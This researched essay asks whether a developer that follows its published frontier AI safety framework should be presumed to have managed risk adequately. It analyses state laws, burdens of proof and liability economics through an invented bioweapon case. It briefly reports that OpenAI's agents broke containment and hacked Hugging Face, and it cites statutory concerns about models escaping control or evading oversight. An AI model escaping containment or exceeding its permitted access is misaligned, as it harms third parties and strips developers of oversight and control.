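# Should following a frontier safety framework create a rebuttable presumption of adequate risk management?

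## Frontier safety frameworks and the duty of reasonable care

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and respond to any it finds. The big developers began writing these documents voluntarily. California law now requires them to publish a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. This raises a question for regulators and for tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them. If a developer has followed its framework, should a court or agency presume that it managed its risks adequately unless someone proves otherwise?

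Suppose a company trains a model and, before releasing it, runs the tests that its framework prescribes for help with biological weapons. The model scores below the company's danger threshold, the responsible executives sign off, and the company releases it with the usual safeguards. A year later, three people use the model to make and spread a pathogen, killing sixty people. The families sue, and the company produces complete, orderly records. The families' expert accepts the records but argues that the tests were too easy. The testers spent a few days putting single questions to the model, which the framework allowed, while the attackers worked through the problem with it for months.

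Both sides can be right. The company's records prove adherence, meaning that it did what its framework required. The families dispute adequacy, meaning whether the measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level, regardless of what the framework required. A developer can also fail on adherence and still be safe, for example if it skips a promised test on a model too weak to help anyone cause harm. A presumption would treat proof of adherence as proof of adequacy unless rebutted.

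### What a framework contains

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has the most convenient list of what a framework should contain. It names ten topics that a "frontier AI framework" must address. All ten concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

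The core of a framework has four steps. First, the developer sets thresholds, the levels of capability at which it thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Some developers use several tiers. Second, it runs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Third, if the model has, the developer applies safeguards, such as filters that block weapons questions or limits on who may use the model. Fourth, someone decides whether those safeguards are good enough for the model to be released or used heavily inside the company. Every step requires the developer's judgement, including where to set the threshold, how hard to push the model in testing, and how much protection is enough. In the invented case, the testing step failed, and the later steps could not make up for it because the stronger safeguards apply only when tests show that a model has reached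 a threshold.

A framework must also describe how the developer protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It must cover internal governance, the use of outside assessors, the response to serious incidents, how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and how it revises the framework. It must also address risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

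There is wide agreement on these headings. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, international instruments and industry proposals. All of them included a written framework, its publication, an assessment of risk, and measures to reduce that risk. But two developers can both have a section on biological weapons and set very different tests under it.

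### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Leading AI companies began signing the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and twenty eventually did. CSIS counts these voluntary promises among the lightest of the nine instruments. California was meanwhile considering a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt protocols embodying a "duty to take reasonable care" against models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), written while the bill was pending, the legal scholar Bryan Choi highlighted this central phrase and considered the requirement a step in the right direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

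SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which took effect on January 1, 2026, takes a different approach. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. They must review it every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff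 from the evaluation group METR, concludes that the commitments a developer makes in its framework are now legally binding.

The statute omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. In the legislative findings, the California Legislature observed that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but these findings impose no obligation. Developers must describe their approach to each of the ten topics, but the statute sets no minimum threshold, test or safeguard for any of them. The fourth topic mentions "adequacy" only as something the developer reviews for itself before deployment. California therefore requires developers to follow their frameworks but largely lets them decide what those frameworks require.

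That choice was deliberate and defensible. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise favors mandated transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

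Only the state Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Failing to comply with one's own framework is a violation, but causing harm is not in itself. Many problems also fall below the statute's thresholds. Loss of control over a model, for example, is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state took the position that the episode did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

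New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final text on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules, which could eventually make the topics more specific than California's.

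Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalties match New York's, and again only the Attorney General can seek them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but under the engrossed bill, the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three framework duties in force.

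### What an injured person must prove

The families in the invented case cannot collect a civil penalty, but they can sue for negligence, which means failing to take the care that a prudent person would take in the circumstances. Negligence is mostly judge-made law and differs somewhat from state to state, but its elements are stable: a duty, a breach of that duty, causation, and an injury. The person suing must prove that each is more likely than not.

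Duty is usually easy to establish. Choi describes the modern tendency of courts to recognize a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, so a victim need not have had a contract with the developer or used the model. A developer might still argue that it owed nothing to distant strangers whom nobody could have foreseen at release, and some courts might agree. The developer's own framework would weaken that argument, because a company that has published a threshold for biological weapons will struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen victims of such a weapon.

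Causation is harder to prove, and it has two parts. First, the families must show that the deaths would not have happened without the company's carelessness. This requires showing that longer tests would have revealed the danger, that the company would then have added safeguards, and that those safeguards would have stopped these attackers. The company will reply that the three attackers would have found another model or a good library. Second, the families must show that the link between the carelessness and the deaths was not too remote. A third party's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, although Choi points out that courts have sometimes treated people who hijack a system as a foreseeable danger. He dismisses the idea that the model's own unpredictable behavior would relieve its maker of liability, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is the maker's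 own act.

Sixty deaths plainly count as injury, but purely financial losses often do not. A model-assisted cyberattack that stopped a thousand businesses from trading, but damaged nothing physical, could therefore leave many of them without a claim. Negligence law also does not cover carelessness that hurts nobody, so a private plaintiff could not sue over a skipped test on a model that never did any damage, although the Attorney General of California could seek a penalty for it.

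That leaves breach, the element on which a framework bears most directly. The classic account of it comes from an American appeals judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

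B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best read as how much the precaution would have lowered the probability of harm. Suppose that longer tests and the safeguards they would have triggered would have cost the company $20 million, including the cost of delay, and that the attack did $10 billion of harm, counting the lives lost. If those measures would have cut the chance of such an attack by half a percentage point, they would have avoided $50 million in expected harm, and omitting them was careless. If they would have cut it by a tenth of a point, they would have avoided $10 million, and the company acted reasonably. Nobody has data that could distinguish between those two probabilities. Juries seldom do this arithmetic. The judge asks them what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and the formula roughly describes what they weigh in answering.

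Adherence to a framework matters to that inequality only as evidence of what the developer knew, which precautions it had considered, and what other careful companies were doing. Choi notes that compliance with an industry's standards is no defense if the whole industry takes too little precaution, and that compliance with well-made public standards may be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but is not automatic proof. A standard the defendant wrote for itself would presumably carry less weight than either.

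An exception in tort law could change this analysis. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, so a doctor who follows an established school of practice has taken due care even if other doctors disagree with that school. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness, because their practices are still changing fast and there is little agreement on which work. If courts took that view, a company whose framework resembled its competitors' would have most of what it needed to win on breach, even without a presumption.

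### What the state laws leave to private suits

SB 53 neither gives injured people a right to sue nor takes one away. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and the only private lawsuit the statute provides for is one by an employee who has suffered retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation. Under section 5(c), the new duties add to those under other law, relieve nobody of those other duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." The families can therefore bring the same negligence claim they could have brought before SB 53, and the company's adherence to its framework gives it no statutory protection against that claim.

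Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute is enough in some settings to prove breach of duty. A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, but whether an injured person may use that violation to prove breach remains open, because the statute contains no provision on the question.

New York and Illinois lawmakers were more explicit, providing that violations of their acts create no private right of action. Both acts also preserve existing remedies, as California's does. Under New York's act, a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

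A presumption of adequate risk management would thus be new to all three laws, and there are four main positions on whether to add it. Some would presume reasonable care whenever a developer proves that it published a framework and followed it. Others would grant the presumption only after an independent body has examined the developer's work. Opponents would grant no presumption and let the judge or jury weigh adherence as one piece of evidence. A fourth group would let developers rely on the presumption before a regulator but never against someone their model has injured.

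## How a rebuttable presumption changes the burden of proof

Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party proves one fact (the "basic fact"), the court takes another fact (the "presumed fact") as true unless the opponent brings enough evidence against it. How much evidence is enough varies greatly between presumptions. Some versions would give an AI developer almost nothing it does not already have, while others would end most lawsuits before they reached a jury.

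### From basic fact to presumed fact

*Presumptions and Burden of Proof*, Méndez's 2003 study for California's law reform commission, explains the mechanism with a contract dispute. The plaintiff claims that he accepted the defendant's offer by letter, and the defendant replies that no letter came. The plaintiff's secretary testifies to addressing, stamping and posting the letter, but nobody can testify that it arrived. Without a presumption, a jury could infer from the posting that the letter arrived, but would not have to. California law presumes that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter arrives. If the defendant offers no evidence that it didn't, the judge instructs the jurors that they must find that the defendant received the letter if they believe the secretary's testimony.

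For a frontier developer, the basic fact would be that it published a framework and followed it when testing and releasing the model. The presumed fact would be that it managed the risk adequately or, in negligence terms, took reasonable care. The party that wants the presumption has to prove the basic fact. In the hypothetical case of the sixty deaths, the company would still have to produce its test results and sign-offs and show that they met the framework's requirements.

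The families could contest either the basic fact, that the company followed its framework, or the presumed fact, that it took reasonable care. To contest the basic fact, they could show, for example, that the company skipped a test or that its executives approved the release before the results came in. Méndez notes that such evidence does not rebut the presumption. It leaves the jury to decide whether the basic fact is true, and the judge tells the jurors that if they find the company followed its framework, they must find that it took reasonable care. If they find that it did not follow the framework, the presumption never arises. The families would still have to prove that the company was careless, since a company can break a promise in its framework without being careless.

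Alternatively, the families could accept the company's records and rebut the presumed fact by showing that the company was careless even though it followed its framework. Their expert does this by arguing that the tests were too easy. The families can make both arguments in the same trial.

Much depends on how the rule defines following the framework, the basic fact that triggers the presumption. If any departure defeats the presumption, every trial will begin with a review of hundreds of pages of company procedure, and a developer will lose its protection over a trivial lapse. If "substantial" adherence is enough, a developer that skipped a crucial test might still keep the presumption.

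### Thayer's theory and Morgan's

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to go to the jury. If a party fails to meet it, the judge rules against that party. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. California's Evidence Code uses "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of persuasion. Méndez criticizes this usage because lawyers may take the phrase to mean both.

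Legal scholars long disagreed about which of these duties a presumption should affect. The California Law Revision Commission summarized the dispute in its official comments on the state's 1965 Evidence Code, which Ford Motor Co. (2020) reproduced in a court filing. James Thayer, writing in 1898, thought presumptions arose because judges had seen one fact accompany another so often that they stopped asking for proof of both. On this view, a presumption affects only the duty to produce evidence, and it disappears as soon as the opponent brings evidence from which a jury could find the contrary. In the contract case, the defendant would end the presumption by testifying that he never received the letter. The judge would not mention the presumption to the jurors, who would weigh his denial against the ordinary likelihood that posted mail arrives.

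Critics named this the "bursting bubble" theory. The presumption disappears even if the jurors believe none of the contrary evidence, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe it.

Half a century later, Edmund Morgan considered this too weak. Lawmakers often create presumptions for reasons of fairness or policy as well as probability. Morgan argued that if the policy is important enough to require a finding when nobody contradicts the presumed fact, it should also prevail when the jurors are evenly divided or disbelieve the contradicting evidence. He would therefore make the opponent persuade the jury that the presumed fact is false. Méndez gives the example of a driver who injures someone while speeding. Once the injured person proves the violation, California law presumes the driver was negligent, and the driver must convince the jury that speeding was reasonable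 in the circumstances.

Congress had to choose between the two theories when it enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. According to the drafting notes in Justia's *Rule 301*, the advisory committee proposed Morgan's approach and rejected Thayer's because it gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives tried a compromise in which a presumption would count as evidence instead of vanishing or shifting the burden of persuasion. The Senate, whose version became law, objected that jurors cannot sensibly weigh a presumption against testimony, and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after "93 troublesome years".

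Rule 301 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) gives the opponent "the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption" but "does not shift the burden of persuasion". This is close to Thayer's view, except that, according to the conference committee's notes, even after the opponent produces contrary evidence, a federal judge may tell jurors that they may infer the presumed fact from the basic fact.

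However, federal courts would rarely apply Rule 301 to a claim like the families'. Under Rule 302, state law governs the effect of a presumption when state law supplies the claim, and negligence is a state-law claim even when a federal court hears it. If Congress wanted a presumption for AI developers to have the same effect in every state, it would need to write that effect into the statute.

California adopted both theories. Its Evidence Code follows Thayer for presumptions created "to implement no public policy other than to facilitate the determination" of the case at hand (section 603). The jury must assume the presumed fact "unless and until" someone introduces evidence that would support the opposite finding, and then decides "without regard to the presumption" (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 604*). The code follows Morgan for presumptions that serve some further public policy,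 such as the stability of titles to property (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 605*). For these, section 606 places on the opponent "the burden of proof as to the nonexistence of the presumed fact".

A presumption for AI developers would probably fall under section 605 if the legislature did not classify it. Its sponsors would want to encourage companies to publish frameworks and follow them, a policy that goes well beyond shortening trials. Thayer's justification would also be hard to use. California's framework duty has been in force for less than a year, so judges have no long experience of adherence and adequacy going together. The Commission treated the lack of a logical inference behind a presumption as a strong sign that it rests on policy. Calling adherence "prima facie evidence" of care would not settle the classification, because under section 602 that phrase creates a rebuttable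 presumption, and courts often have to work out which kind.

The legislature would probably not have to show that developers who follow a framework usually manage risk adequately. In 1929 the US Supreme Court overturned a Georgia law that presumed a railroad negligent whenever its trains did damage, partly because the Court saw no rational connection between a collision and anyone's negligence. But in 1959 the Court made a life insurer prove that a death was suicide, and the federal advisory committee thought this decision had removed any doubt that presumptions may shift the burden of persuasion in civil cases.

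### Why a presumption of care changes little in a negligence suit

Thayer and Morgan disagreed about which burden a presumption should place on the party opposing it. In a negligence suit against a developer, that party is the injured person, who already bears both burdens. Section 521 of the Evidence Code gives the burden of persuasion to whoever claims that another person failed to take care, and Section 550 initially gives the same party the burden of production.

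Suppose first that there is no presumption. The families' expert testifies that a careful developer would have tested the model for much longer. The judge would end the case without some evidence of this kind, but the testimony is enough to send it to the jury. The families must then persuade the jurors that the company was more likely than not careless.

Under a presumption of Thayer's kind, once the company proves that it followed its framework, the jury must assume reasonable care until the families bring evidence that would support a finding of carelessness. But the families already needed that evidence to get their case to the jury, and their expert has given it, so the presumption disappears as soon as the company invokes it.

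A presumption of Morgan's kind does no more for the company. Once the company proves adherence, the families must persuade the jury that it was careless, but they have had that burden since they sued. The judiciary committee of the California Assembly wrote in its comment on section 606 that whenever the party opposing the presumption already has the same burden, the presumption "can have no effect on the case" and the judge should not instruct the jury about it.

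Before 1965, California's code contained a similar presumption for everybody, that people take ordinary care of their own concerns. The Commission dropped it on the ground that it had never really been a presumption. Nobody had to prove a basic fact to obtain it, and it only assigned the burden of proof to the person alleging carelessness.

The old rule had some force only because of a separate doctrine. In *Smellie v. Southern Pacific* (1931), the California Supreme Court held that a presumption is evidence, which the jury must weigh against the testimony. A claimant whose witnesses had already convinced the jury therefore needed more proof to outweigh the presumption, and nobody could say how much more. The Assembly committee thought this an "intellectually impossible task" for jurors, and section 600 now reads: "A presumption is not evidence." A legislature could revive the doctrine for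 AI developers, but jurors would then face the same problem.

Negligence law has a presumption that shifts the burden of proof, and it works against defendants. When a driver breaks a speed limit, proof of the violation moves the burden of persuasion from the injured person to the driver. A presumption of care for developers that follow their frameworks would put that burden on the injured person, who already has it. Jurors could still infer from a developer's records that it was careful, as they could without any new law.

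### When a presumption does matter

To give developers more than this, a legislature would have to change something else about the lawsuit, for example by raising the standard of proof. Ordinary civil claims must be shown to be more likely true than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities or, in America, a preponderance of the evidence. Some presumptions can be rebutted only by "clear and convincing" evidence, which California courts have described as strong enough "to command the unhesitating assent of every reasonable mind". Section 662 of Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009) contains one such presumption, that the person with legal title to property is also its full beneficial owner.

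The law does not attach a percentage to the clear and convincing standard, but suppose for illustration that it means 75% certainty. If the jurors, after hearing all the evidence, are 60% sure that the company was negligent in testing its model, the families win on that issue on the balance of probabilities. They also win if the company has a presumption of Thayer's or Morgan's kind. They lose if they can rebut the presumption only by clear and convincing evidence, even though the evidence and the jurors' confidence are the same. The result would change in the same way whenever the jurors' confidence was between 50% and 75%.

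Moving the burden of persuasion without raising the standard of proof affects very few cases. Yablon (2003) points out in *A Theory of Presumptions* that under a "more probable than not" standard, the burden should decide only the rare case in which the evidence is evenly balanced.

The higher standard also changes which mistakes courts make. Take 100 cases like the families', and assume that the juries' 60% confidence is well founded, so that the company was careless in 60 of them and careful in 40. The ordinary standard holds the company liable every time and is wrong in 40 cases. The higher standard excuses it every time and is wrong in 60. That can still be the better rule if one mistake is much worse than the other. Let p be the probability that the company was careless. Holding it liable does less expected harm than excusing it when

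p × (cost of excusing a careless company) > (1 − p) × (cost of blaming a careful one).

A 75% threshold is right only if blaming a careful company is three times as bad as excusing a careless one. One argument for that ratio might be that fear of liability would keep useful models off the market, but the victims of a careless company would have a strong counterargument.

A legislature could also limit what counts as rebuttal. New Jersey presumes that a drug maker's warning is adequate if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. According to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Supreme Court's Latest Decision Affecting Pharmaceutical Multicounty*, a plaintiff can overcome this presumption in only three ways, one of which requires clear and convincing evidence. Ordinary expert testimony that the warning could have been better is therefore not enough.

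A rebuttable presumption can end a case before trial. In litigation over the acne drug Accutane, 532 plaintiffs argued that the manufacturer, Roche, should have given stronger warnings about inflammatory bowel disease, and relied on excerpts from its internal documents. In 2015 the trial court granted Roche summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, because the plaintiffs had failed to overcome the presumption attached to the warnings used after 2002, according to the New Jersey Courts' summary of the case. Arnold & Porter's *NJ Supreme Court Ends Accutane Cases in a Significant Opinion* (2018) reports that the state's highest court ended more than 500 of the suits in October 2018.

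This early dismissal may be worth more to a company than any advantage in front of a jury, since it avoids the cost of a trial and much of the pressure to settle. If a similar statute let the families rebut the presumption only by proving that the company had concealed its test results, no jury would hear their expert. But the New Jersey presumption rests on agency approval, which California's framework law does not require. The FDA examined and approved Roche's warnings, whereas no agency has to approve a developer's tests before the developer releases a model.

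Even a presumption with no formal effect on the burdens could influence jurors if a statute required the judge to describe it to them. *Wright, et al v. Ford Motor Co* (Garwood, 2007) recounts a Texas case in which a Ford Expedition backed over a three-year-old boy and killed him. The judge instructed the jury on a state presumption that protects manufacturers whose designs comply with federal safety standards. The jury found for Ford on the design claim, and the parents appealed, objecting to the instruction among other things. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the instruction influenced the jury.

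Yablon gives a reason to think such instructions have some influence. Lawyers fight hard over rules that shift the burden of persuasion, even though the rules should seldom change the result. He suggests they do so because the rules frame the question. People judging something uncertain tend to anchor on whatever they are told to consider first and adjust too little from there. Jurors who hear that the law presumes a company was careful if it followed its framework may spend their time on whether it did so, and less on whether the framework's tests were any good. This explanation is plausible, but Yablon bases it on general research on judgment and does not measure what juries do.

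A presumption of care has a real effect where the developer would otherwise have to prove that it took care. The law already reverses the burden in some settings. In California, a storage company that loses goods a customer delivered undamaged must prove that it was not negligent. The Commission explains that courts consider which party knows the facts and has the evidence when they decide whether to depart from the usual allocation. An AI developer has the test records, the model and the staff who ran the tests, so a legislature could reasonably reverse the burden for catastrophic harm.

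In such a suit, Thayer's presumption would protect a developer that proved adherence only until the families brought their expert. The developer would then have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Under Morgan's presumption, the families would have to persuade the jury that the developer had been careless. Lawmakers could therefore use Morgan's presumption as an incentive, so that a developer that followed a published framework would face an ordinary negligence suit, while one that did not would have to prove its own care.

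### The options in order of strength

Lawmakers can let adherence count as modest evidence, give it complete protection, or choose something in between. The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest and applies each to the families' suit, assuming the jury ends up 60% sure that the company was negligent. The results cover only negligence, and the families must also prove causation.

| Legal effect of adherence | What it does in an ordinary negligence suit | Result at 60% |
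|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence of care | The jury weighs it with all the other evidence | Families win |
| Presumption affecting production | The jury assumes care until the families bring evidence that could support the opposite finding | Families win |
| Presumption affecting persuasion | The families must persuade the jury that the company was careless, as they had to anyway | Families win |
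| Presumption rebuttable only by clear and convincing evidence | The families must meet a higher standard of proof | Families lose |
| Safe harbor with exceptions | The company is not liable unless an exception applies | Families lose, unless an exception applies |
| Full immunity | The families have no claim | Families lose |

The main change comes in the fourth row. In the first three, the jury decides the issue by judging the company's conduct under the ordinary standard. California is in the first row today because SB 53 leaves negligence law unchanged and a developer can offer its records to the jury like any other evidence.

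With a safe harbor, the jury's 60% no longer matters. The developer escapes liability if it meets the stated conditions, even if everyone agrees that it was careless, so the parties argue about the conditions and exceptions instead. A safe harbor is usually an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and prove. With immunity, the defendant doesn't have to do even that. A "conclusive" presumption also belongs near this end of the table, although it is called a presumption, because no evidence can rebut it. The Commission regarded such presumptions as rules of substantive law more than rules of evidence. A statute that conclusively presumed reasonable care from adherence would be a safe harbor without exceptions.

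An option's legal label does not determine its place in the ranking. The Texas presumption in the Ford case is rebuttable on its face, but it is unusually broad because it presumes that the manufacturer is "not liable", where a narrower law would presume only that it took care. The Texas Supreme Court applied it in *American Honda Motor Co. v. Milburn* (2024), a suit over the seat belts in a Honda Odyssey, and ruled for Honda without ordering a new trial. In a separate opinion (available on FindLaw), one justice objected that the majority had added requirements no claimant could meet and had in effect made the presumption conclusive. The justice also noted that the majority denied limiting claimants to the two grounds of rebuttal it described, but identified no others. If that criticism is right, manufacturers in Texas have something close to immunity under a statute whose text provides only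 a rebuttable presumption.

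## The case for protecting developers who follow a published framework

A developer deciding whether to release a model knows which tests it has run and what its framework requires, but not whether a jury, years later and after a disaster, will agree that it took reasonable care. Supporters of legal protection want to settle that question in advance for any developer that publishes a serious framework and follows it. A rule about burdens of proof would not be enough, since an injured person already has to prove carelessness. Supporters want the law to prevent juries from mistakenly finding a careful company negligent.

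### Vague standards, hindsight and ruin

Reasonable care is a workable rule for drivers because most jurors drive and broadly agree on what careful driving looks like. People don't agree in the same way on how to test an AI model for help with biological weapons. A developer has to decide how many biologists to hire for the test, how many weeks to give them, and how well the model must do for the result to be a concern. In the invented case of the sixty deaths, two juries could hear the same witnesses on those choices and reach opposite verdicts.

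Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming based a federal bill on this complaint. According to the findings in the US Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, unclear liability for AI errors creates "uncertainty that impedes the responsible integration" of AI into professional work and the wider economy.

Hindsight makes the vagueness worse. In a 1995 experiment by the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three quarters of the people who considered a flood risk in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify another precaution. Other participants were told that the flood had happened, and a majority of them judged the decision to go without the precaution negligent. Similarly, a jury in the families' case would know that the model helped to kill sixty people, and would have to imagine how the test results looked beforehand. The jurors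 would tend to overestimate P, the probability of the accident in Learned Hand's formula. A published framework offers some defense against this, because the developer set its standard before anyone knew the outcome.

One mistaken verdict could also destroy a company that had done nothing wrong. California's framework duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the hypothetical attack did $10 billion of harm. Managers who fear ruin will react to that risk more strongly than its low probability justifies, and they might delay a useful model or keep it from researchers who need it. But bankruptcy limits what a company can lose. A developer worth $2 billion can pay at most $2 billion toward a $10 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit is already weaker than it should be for the very largest harms. The argument from ruinous damages works best for harms that would frighten managers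 but that their company could still pay for.

Supporters also want to reward companies that make serious commitments, which current law does badly. California's SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks. A company that promises six weeks of testing by twenty biologists is in violation if it stops after five weeks, while one that promises "appropriate expert testing" could hardly be in violation at all. If the first company keeps its promise and is later sued, its compliance is only evidence for the jury to weigh. Legal protection could give companies a reason to make precise promises, but only if vague ones did not qualify. Otherwise, a company could get the same protection with less risk of a violation by keeping its promises vague.

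### What uncertainty costs

The economist John Calfee and the legal scholar Richard Craswell showed in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) that a company that cannot predict how much care a court will require may take more or less care than is worthwhile. The usual case for protection focuses on companies that take too much.

Suppose that due care costs a developer $10 million and leaves a 0.2% chance that its model will cause a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $20 million, so the total cost to society is $30 million. Suppose also that no other level of care would lower this total.

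If courts never made mistakes, this developer would pay only for its precautions. But suppose that after a disaster there is a 20% chance that a jury would wrongly find it negligent. That adds 20% of $20 million, or $4 million, to its expected costs, for a total of $14 million. Now suppose the developer can spend another $2 million on things that impress jurors without making the model any safer, such as longer reports and a consultant's letter approving the tests. This reduces the chance of a wrongful verdict to 5%, and the expected cost of one to $1 million. The developer's total is now $13 million, so it spends the extra money because doing so saves it $1 million, even though the $2 million is wasted from society's point of view.

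A legal rule would remove the waste if it reliably prevented wrongful verdicts against a developer that had taken $10 million worth of care. A presumption that left the ordinary standard of proof in place would barely change the 20%. The calculation therefore supports either a safe harbor or a presumption that only clear and convincing evidence can rebut.

Uncertainty can also make carelessness cheaper than care. Suppose the developer could run a program that costs $6 million and leaves $30 million in expected harm. If it had to pay for every disaster, its total cost would be $36 million, and it would never choose this program. But the families may fail to prove that the company was careless or that better tests would have prevented the attack. If they would win only 20% of the time, the developer's expected liability is $6 million and its total cost is $12 million, less than the $13 million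 or $14 million that a careful developer pays. Protection for due care would correct this too, because a developer that could obtain it for $10 million would have no reason to spend $12 million on the careless program. This is a better economic argument than the one about waste, because here protection would increase safety as well as reduce paperwork.

Both arguments fail if the law protects the wrong level of care. If the $6 million program also qualifies for protection, the developer saves $4 million by choosing it over due care, but the total cost to society rises from $30 million to $36 million. The table compares the main cases in millions of dollars. The last column adds the cost of precautions to the expected harm and leaves out liability, which only determines who pays for the harm.

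| What the developer does | Precautions | Expected liability | Developer's total | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due care, no protection | 10 | 4 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| Due care plus extra paperwork, no protection | 12 | 1 | 13 | 20 | 32 |
| Due care, protected | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Weaker program, protected | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 36 |

The protected standard does not have to be perfect. Without protection, a developer that overspends costs society $32 million. Protecting a program that costs $9 million and leaves $22 million in expected harm would lower the total to $31 million, a small improvement. But lawmakers would have great difficulty telling a good standard from a bad one, because nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model finely enough to distinguish the 0.2% chance of disaster that due care leaves in this example from the 0.3% that the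 weaker program leaves.

### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed a strong version of this protection as Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill covered any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

The bill protected these developers only against claims for "critical harm", meaning that a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm also had to come either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

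A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. It would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness is worse than carelessness and usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

The protocol had to contain a "high-level summary" of seven things:

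- how the developer tests for critical harm;
- its danger thresholds, and what it might do if a model reaches one;
- its safeguards, and how it judges whether they work;
- whether and how it uses outside assessors;
- its cybersecurity, including how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it monitors the models it deploys and would respond to harm;
- how it decides that a model's risks are new enough to need further assessment.

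The transparency report had to name the model, summarize the test results and describe what the developer had done about any risks it found. The developer could redact either document to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information.

These conditions also had exceptions. A developer needed neither document if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as complying if it either agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or signed an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Under either option, the text required the developer to have produced a protocol but did not repeat the condition that the developer had followed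 it.

Some of these terms would have produced odd results. The invented attack killed sixty people. If it seriously injured fewer than forty others and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, the harm would not have been "critical" and the families could have brought an ordinary negligence claim. If it had killed a hundred people, the company could have claimed the bill's protection. The condition about following the protocol covered only the period before release, so a company that promised to watch for misuse afterwards, and then didn't, could apparently have kept its protection.

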